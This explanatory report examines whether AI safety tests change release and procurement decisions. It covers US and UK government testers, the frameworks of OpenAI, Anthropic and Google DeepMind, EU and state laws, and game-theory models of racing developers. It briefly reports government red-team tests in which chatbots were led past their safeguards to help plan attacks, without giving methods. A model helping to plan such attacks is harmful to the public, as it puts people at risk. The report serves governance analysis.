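# Whether AI safety analyses are carried into deployment decisions

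## Safety analyses, deployment decisions and what links them

Companies that build general-purpose AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or giving advice on weapons, and write up the results. Government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom test many of the same systems, mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies. The tests focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which come from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Senior executives decide whether a company releases a system, and officials decide whether a government agency uses one in its own work. The people who run the tests usually lack the authority to make either decision. It is hard for outsiders to establish whether test results change these decisions, because testers and their superiors mostly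 communicate in private.

### Who tests and who decides

Developers employ safety teams to test their models before launch and report on the risks. These teams may answer to the same executives who set the launch date.

The main US government tester of AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Its NIST home page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the name it took in 2026, but most published accounts call it CAISI.

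Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests leading models before and after launch and says it uses its close access to companies to support their safety decisions. It moved into the Cabinet Office under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026.

In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the US Department of War, was taking a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives the NSA's director the power to decide which models have cyber capabilities above a classified threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".

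Under the executive order, the NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director before designating a model. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in the defence authorisation act for 2021, advises the President on cybersecurity policy and coordinates it across agencies, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director*.

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the whole federal government and oversees more than $116 billion in federal contracts. It also runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can try AI models, and has enlisted CAISI to help test those models before agencies deploy them.

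### Safety analyses

A safety analysis is any test, review or report that estimates the harm an AI system could do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model in use, such as filters on its answers or limits on who can use it. The definition of a safety analysis is broad because the field has no settled vocabulary. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) noted that people disagree even about the word "evaluation". Some mean only tests of the model and its outputs, while others include studies of its effects on users and society once it is in service. Both count as safety analyses if they estimate harm.

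Capability tests measure what a model can do. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with those of closed models. It estimated that two recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind.

In a safeguard test, the tester tries to get past the protections around a model. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes one from spring 2026, in which investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, covertly tried to get four widely used chatbots to help plan an attack. Strong safeguards can hide a dangerous ability from a tester who wants to measure it, so developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security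 Testing* (May 2026).

Risk reports combine several results to support a conclusion about the overall danger. A common example is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions a more demanding kind, the model report, in which some regulatory frameworks, including one from the European Commission, require a company to explain why it is going ahead with deployment.

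### Deployment decisions and ownership

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* defines deployment as releasing an AI system as a standalone model, an application or a service. This definition leaves out choices that can matter as much for safety. An unreleased model can do damage inside the company that built it, and a government agency that buys a model exposes its staff and the public to the model's flaws. More broadly, a deployment decision is a choice to release, restrict, delay, withdraw, buy or internally use an AI system.

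The Chinese company Z.ai publicly released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, according to NIST. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model that spring. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that the company was not yet comfortable with a public launch and gave access only to a group of approved organisations. Internal use includes GSA's in-house chatbot and a developer letting its engineers write code with a model that customers have not seen.

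Agencies often try a model before buying it. They can test it on USAi and then buy it through the normal federal marketplace, an official told FedScoop. GSA also negotiates OneGov agreements, which let many agencies buy the same AI product, so one purchasing decision may determine what much of the government uses.

Withdrawal reverses an earlier decision to deploy, as when a developer takes a model off its service or an agency switches off a tool its staff have been using. A developer cannot fully withdraw an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the files keep them. A warning after an open release can therefore change much less than the same warning before it.

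Every deployment decision has a decision-maker, the person or body with the authority to deploy, who is often not the analyst. Amazon's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds, explicitly separates the two roles in a passage quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). When a model exceeds one of Amazon's capability thresholds, the team that ran the test reports this to senior leadership, and the report goes to the senior vice-president for the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the proposed safeguards and the evidence that they work, and makes the "go/no-go decision".

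Ownership is recognised authority over an analysis or a decision. It includes the powers to test, see the result, publish it and decide, and different people can hold each one. For example, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June 2026, from unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while it went on testing inside government.

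Ownership can also rest with one official. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for covered frontier models and decide which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. But under this order, the developer still decides whether to release a model after an NSA finding. Participating developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before they share a covered model with other trusted partners, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance.

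### Five outcomes of one finding

In a hypothetical case, a company is two weeks from the public launch of a new model when its testers discover a problem. A user who splits a request into small, innocent-looking steps can get the model to write a working attack on the software that runs water-treatment pumps, and the model's filters don't catch it. The testers write a memo recommending that the company hold the launch until it has a fix. Two weeks is probably too short to train the ability out of the model, but it may be long enough to add a filter or limit the launch to fewer customers.

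- The company cancels the launch. Executives read the memo, conclude that no filter will hold for long, and shelve the model.
- The launch goes ahead on changed terms. The company puts the date back ten days to build a new filter, or opens the model only to security firms that it has vetted.
- The finding goes on file and nothing changes. The executives receive the memo in a thick folder of launch documents, and nobody asks them to rule on it. A sentence about industrial software appears in the system card, and the model comes out on the planned day.
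- The decision-maker overrides the finding. The chief executive reads the memo, answers that a competent attacker could do the same with existing tools, and tells the staff to launch as planned.
- The finding never reaches the decision-maker. A manager thinks the attack far-fetched and cuts it from the summary, so the executives approve the launch without having heard of it.

Uptake occurs when a safety analysis changes whether, when or on what terms someone deploys a system. If a company files the analysis without acting on it, overrides it, or loses it before it reaches the decision-makers, it deploys the system as it would have without the analysis.

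Safety analyses can fail to affect deployment decisions for different reasons. A lost memo suggests a fault in the reporting line. If the chief executive overrides the memo, the reporting line worked, and the explanation must lie in the executive's judgement or incentives. If the memo is filed and never answered, the company may have no rule requiring anyone to respond. Findings from outside a company face a separate reporting problem. According to an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), people who discover flaws in AI systems either email the developer privately, and may never hear back, or shame the company on social media, and neither route ensures a fix.

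Uptake also doesn't measure whether a decision was wise. Testers can overestimate a danger, so the chief executive who overrides the memo could be right about the existing tools. A company that delays for ten days to add a weak filter has taken up the finding but done little about the pumps.

### Why uptake is hard to prove

A safety analysis has been carried into a deployment decision if the decision would have been different had the testers found something else or not looked at all. Nobody can observe that other decision, so any claim that an analysis was carried over rests on indirect evidence.

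Suppose the imagined company postpones its launch by three weeks after the memo. The memo may be the reason, but the company may also have run short of computing capacity or changed its plans after a rival's announcement. Even then, it could cite safety in public because that explanation reflects better on it. To find out, an outsider would look for a launch plan that predates the memo and for the reasons executives gave one another at the time. Companies rarely have cause to publish either. Aggregate figures help little. NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased. A developer might have held one of those models back because of a bad test result, or might just not have finished it.

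Public silence can lead to the opposite error, in which outsiders conclude that a company ignored an analysis it acted on. The company might repair the flaw and say nothing, since describing the repair would tell attackers where to look. To an outsider, this would look like the case in which the manager never passed on the memo. Even a tester who can observe the system directly may not know why it changed. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that after the Government Accountability Office's chatbot tests, two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and the auditors could not determine whether these were safety measures or errors. Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, also described protections they had added since the tests. The timing is equally consistent with a response to the auditors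 and with routine product updates.

Clean results are even harder to interpret. If the testers find nothing and the model is released on schedule, the company may have been prepared to stop the launch over a bad result, or executives may have settled on the date long before and treated the test as a formality. The public record is the same in both cases. It would help to know whether the company had committed in advance to halting the launch if the test produced a specified result, and how it responded to bad results on other occasions.

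A safety test can also influence a model before anyone runs it. Engineers who expect testers to try a certain attack may build a defence against it months ahead. The test then finds no problem and the launch plan does not change, even though expecting the test made the model safer. A count of changed launches would miss this influence. The count would overstate the influence of testing if a company had always planned to start with a few customers for commercial reasons, but later presented the restriction as a response to its safety tests.

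### What each kind of evidence can show

Company policies and laws are the easiest evidence to obtain. They state who must see an analysis and what that person must then do, but not whether anyone did it. Theoretical work on incentives helps identify the conditions under which a rational decision-maker would act on a bad result, though it does not establish how often those conditions hold.

Studies that count developers' responses to outside findings can estimate how often developers respond, which single cases cannot. But the estimate covers only findings that researchers know about, and a developer may reply or issue a patch without changing the deployment. Developers' own reports give the most detail on why a company released a model as it did. But the company chooses what to include, so the reports are better evidence of the reasons it is willing to state than of the reasons it acted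 on.

Overrides and lost findings seldom appear in such reports. Outsiders mostly learn of them from former employees, court records and official investigations, which can include the kind of dated internal documents that would establish what caused a decision. Those sources tend to exist because something went wrong or someone fell out with the company, so they provide little evidence of how a typical launch goes.

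The US government's disputes and interventions of 2026 are few and recent, and they bear mainly on ownership, because agencies argued publicly over who should test models and who could act on the results. When agencies buy or build AI for their own use, the government makes the deployment decision, and auditors can sometimes trace a warning through its files, which they cannot do inside a private company. Other industries have dealt with safety findings for much longer, so their history can show what happened after a rule required decision-makers to respond to them. How far that history applies to AI depends on how closely a frontier model resembles an aircraft or a drug, whose hazards engineers and doctors have had decades to learn to measure.

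## What company policies and laws require decision-makers to do with an analysis

A manager can more easily leave a finding out of a summary when no rule names who must receive a safety analysis and who must respond to it. Large AI developers publish such rules in their safety frameworks. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes these frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) as a foundation for laws in the European Union, California and New York. Most of the rules require a developer to write an analysis and tell certain people about it, but far fewer require it to hold back a model after a bad result.

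### Who decides at three developers

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

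The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and can recommend deployment, further testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The ban on deploying an unsafe High model is less strict than it sounds, because the leaders who decide whether to launch also make the final decision on whether the risk is low enough.

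An April 2025 article, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, reported that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the board committee and that chief executive Sam Altman had left it. The framework did not name the members of the advisory group, so it is hard to tell how independent they are of the executives they advise.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, internal experts draft a Risk Report covering all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term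 Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

The board and the Trust must themselves approve the report if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose (marginal risk). This rule takes the decision away from the two executives when competition is most likely to sway them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An external launch can go ahead only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The revision extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

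| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the analysis | Internal testing teams | Internal subject experts | Internal teams, as a safety case |
| Who reviews it | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff and usually outside experts | Corporate governance body |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Corporate governance body |
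| Can the decision-maker override the analysts? | Yes, leadership can reject the group's advice | Yes, the two executives judge whether the assessment is adequate | Yes, the body judges whether the safety case is adequate |
| Written reasons | Published reasoning for major deployments | Risk Report explains whether and why benefits justify the risks | Safety case gives the argument for deployment |
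| Who is told | Board committee, and the public in summary | Board, Trust, at least 200 staff in full, and the public with redactions | Governance body, and governments in some cases of serious risk |

All three companies let the decision-maker disagree with the people who ran the tests. Their frameworks do make it harder for executives to say they never saw a finding.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. If it determines that it is using a model internally that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Staff could therefore be working with such a model for weeks before the public analysis appears. The Responsible Scaling Officer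 still has to approve relevant deployment decisions, and the next Risk Report must discuss whether internal deployments made since the previous report look reasonable in hindsight.

Outside review can also come after the decision. Anthropic sends a report to its external reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally decided. Anthropic says it will try to complete external review before the board and Trust see the report, and that it may later require this.

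### What Anthropic changed about pausing

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with a set of safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

In October 2024 Anthropic loosened the tests behind this promise. It stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms. The policy still committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed for cases where a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not yet supply. Anthropic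 then had to reduce the risk to acceptable levels until the safeguards were ready.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One of its industry-wide recommendations covers developers whose models could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. These developers should be able to make a strong argument that their products will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic says it expects to meet that standard, but it does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if its rivals do not.

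Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. Both situations involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
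- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.

If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. The policy does not require Anthropic to pause when several companies are close together and some of them have weak safeguards. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

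Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) quoted an executive who had told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

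OpenAI's April 2025 framework already contained a similar exception that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Critics objected that Anthropic had given up the main benefit of committing in advance. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, called the change the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to make the change and might still act well without a binding rule. In a companion post, he argued that a policy built on "strong arguments", whose contents Anthropic can change at any time, depends on trusting the company. He thought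 the most important parts were the regular reports and the points at which senior executives, the board or the Trust could veto a major advance.

Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also disagreed about what the original promise had meant. One pointed out that an earlier essay on such commitments had discussed escape clauses and presented government policy as the main hope. Another replied that the essay had clearly described delaying AI development if safeguards were not ready, and that it would be odd to infer an unstated exception for cases where rivals continued.

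The old promise was probably weaker than its critics suggest, since Anthropic could and did rewrite it. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. But because the old promise was public, it still made continuing without safeguards harder, as Anthropic would have had to break the promise or openly withdraw it. Since February 2026, Anthropic can continue in many more situations without doing either.

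After readers questioned the new wording of its policy, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. The current version adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even where no commitment applies.

### Who declares that a threshold has been crossed

A rule that depends on a threshold takes effect only once someone decides that a model has reached it, and a lot can depend on that judgement. For example, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

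Acceleration counts only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Progress compounds, so twice the rate means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a baseline year, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". A year at double the rate would match two baseline years and produce an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9).

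Anthropic narrowed this definition in July 2026. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. The company said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, in which better AI helps developers build even better AI faster, and that this had been hard to define.

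METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, then disagreed with Anthropic about how clearly Anthropic's models fell short of the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

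METR published its review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed acceleration. But it is unclear whether the company now has any model that counts as "highly capable", and its remaining duties to delay depend on that term.

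Meeting the threshold does not in itself require a halt. Anthropic's plan at this level includes ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic must also obtain an external review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and whose redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications of its finding.

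### The European Union's acceptance step

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks" (large-scale dangers to public health, safety or society), and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

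Under the Safety and Security chapter, a developer may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. For each risk, the developer defines in advance the levels it will accept, usually in terms of what a model can do. It then compares its test results with those levels, allowing a margin for error. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, it must take measures to reduce them, such as adding safeguards, restricting the release or withdrawing the model. It then repeats the assessment.

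Of these rules, this comes closest to requiring a developer to refuse deployment. Its weak point is that each developer proposes and applies its own criteria. The developer must still explain its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. In a model report, it must justify why the risks are acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it made the decision. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office does not approve releases in advance. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks.

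The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore reassess a model that its developer judged too leniently, though probably after release.

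### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

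California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess the risks of their models. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of those assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use.

SB 53 also requires the company to follow its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set a level of risk at which a company must refuse to deploy. A company that carefully assessed a model, published an alarming summary and released the model anyway would break the law only if its own framework prohibited the release or if it violated another duty, such as the ban on misleading statements.

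The best-known safety policies may not be the ones that California enforces, so it matters which document counts as the framework under SB 53. Anthropic states that it addresses the law in separate compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework covering California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond current legal requirements. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complained that Anthropic had shown it would write one document for the law and another "for real". A separate document may simply match the statute's definitions more closely. But a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy probably falls outside the duty to comply, although California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic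 risk and how a company manages it.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments removed the ban.

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework, comply with it and disclose their risk assessments when they release a model. They have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

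Anthropic's chief executive has since called for stronger federal legislation, with mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on AI systems that improve themselves (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), the plan would require companies to assess certain risks before they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block commercial releases and internal use if they found the risks unacceptable. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state agency that power.

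### Checking whether developers follow their rules

Companies control most of the records that would show whether they followed these rules. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review does not assess whether the company's decisions were sound. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. If a report proves well founded and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board and may choose to tell the public.

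In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not explicitly designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

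Anthropic began to track the missing techniques, but it dealt with the other two lapses partly by changing the rules. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work, and dropped the fixed safety margin because its methods could not reliably measure it. Both changes may have been sensible, but they meant that the same conduct a year later would have complied with the policy.

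## Incentives: when a test result can change a release decision

Most company policies and laws let executives release a model after a bad test result if they can justify it. Whether they act on the result therefore depends partly on whether they gain by doing so. A simple decision-theory model gives the conditions under which they gain. It treats the company as a single decision-maker that compares gains and losses in money, and leaves out office politics and honest mistakes.

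### The cut-off

Suppose that releasing an AI system now is worth B to the company, compared with holding it back. With probability p, the release causes harm that costs society H. The company bears only a share of that harm, s, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Its expected loss is p × s × H, so release pays when

p < B / (sH)

The right-hand side is the cut-off, the highest probability of harm at which the company still gains by releasing. A test result can change the decision only if it moves p across the cut-off.

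Suppose B is $0.5 billion, H is $10 billion, and the chance of harm before testing is 5%. Suppose also that the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test flags 40 of the dangerous models and 95 of the safe ones, so about 30% of flagged models are dangerous (40 out of 135). It passes 10 dangerous models and 855 safe ones, so a clean result lowers the chance of harm to about 1.2%.

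A company that bears all the harm (s = 1) has a cut-off of 5%, so it holds back a flagged model and releases one that passes. If the company bears a tenth of the harm (s = 0.1), the cut-off is 50%, and it releases the model even if the test flags it. The test result no longer affects the decision when s falls below about 0.17, because the cut-off then exceeds 30%.

Executives at the second company could understand the test perfectly and still ignore it. If they followed it, they would give up an average of $67.5 million in gains per planned release to avoid $40 million in losses of their own, although doing so would also spare everyone else $360 million in expected harm.

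A test with fewer false alarms could change the company's decision. If the test wrongly flagged only 4% of safe models, a positive result would raise the estimated chance of harm to 51%, just above the company's cut-off.

An official who must approve releases can have the opposite incentive. Suppose the official takes all the blame for harm but bears only a tenth of the cost of delay. For this official, the gain from release is $0.05 billion and the cut-off is a 0.5% chance of harm. A clean result leaves the chance of harm at 1.2%, so the official refuses. The test would have to catch about 92% of dangerous models for this official to approve a release after a clean result.

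| Decision-maker | Cut-off | Positive result (30%) | Clean result (1.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that bears all the harm | 5% | Holds back | Releases |
| Company that bears a tenth of the harm | 50% | Releases | Releases |
| Official who bears all the blame and a tenth of the cost of delay | 0.5% | Refuses | Refuses |

### Changing the terms of a release

A test result may change the terms of a launch even when the company would never cancel it. Suppose the company with s = 0.1 could start with a small group of customers, which would cost it $50 million and halve the expected harm. After a positive result, the company expects to lose about $300 million, so the limited launch would save it about $150 million. The saving would be only about $6 million after a clean result and $25 million with no test. Both are less than the $50 million cost, so the company would limit the launch only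 after a positive result.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety frameworks deal mainly with whether to deploy a model and say little about the order in which people get access. It studies models that can find software flaws. An attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, so releasing the model to both at once preserves the attacker's advantage. Releasing it to defenders first gives them time to catch up. Mozilla used early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before any public release of the model.

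In calculations by Landolt and colleagues, early access for defenders was also the developer's best choice, but they counted the defenders' welfare as part of the developer's payoff. A company that cared less about defenders would give them a shorter head start.

A company can also learn about a danger by releasing its product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a company over two periods. The company either releases its product at once or spends the first period testing it. An early release shows for certain whether the product is safe, and the company can withdraw it if not. The test catches only some unsafe products, and if it catches too few, the company ignores it and either releases at once or never does. When the company cares equally about both periods, the test must catch at least half of unsafe products to affect the decision. This reasoning does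 not apply to open-weight models, which a developer cannot fully withdraw.

### Competition between developers

Competition can raise B, because a company that waits may lose customers to a rival. In the worked example, a gain of $3 billion would raise the cut-off to 30% even for a company that bore all the harm, so a positive result would no longer stop the company from releasing.

Choi and colleagues found that competition can lead companies to release a product before testing it, even when the test is perfect. For example, suppose two companies' products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 10% chance that they are unsafe. Each company would earn 1 unit of profit per period if it had the market to itself and its product were safe, and would pay 9.5 units if it were unsafe. Releasing alone before the test therefore loses 0.05 units on average in the first period (0.9 − 0.95). But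 if the company that launches first keeps three-quarters of the later market instead of half, the head start is worth 0.225 units (0.9 × 0.25). That is more than the first-period loss, so each company launches without waiting for the test, even though the two would earn more if they both waited.

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team that lowers its safety level is therefore more likely to win, and more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

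The teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level slightly gains a better chance of overtaking the others, worth e × safety ÷ μ per unit of safety given up. It also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs 1/n. The two effects balance at

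safety level = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this figure exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, both take full precautions.

This race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about capabilities. With two teams and the same values, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. A leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. The teams in this model already know exactly what risk they are taking, so a better safety test would not help them.

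*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies join, each spends a larger share on speed. Once the market is large enough, they race even though the expected value of reaching their goal is negative. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do this "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Its cut-off therefore reflects only the harm that its own release adds, which resembles the marginal-risk argument in Anthropic's policy.

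Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated the effect of a common limit on research. In the baseline scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three accepted the limit that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. Restraint by one developer would achieve much less, because its rivals would only partly slow down.

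The 75% figure is another group's judgement, and Gan presents the results as illustrations. The results still distinguish two kinds of policy. Requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan argues that the audits could reduce risk but would leave each company with as much to gain from going faster.

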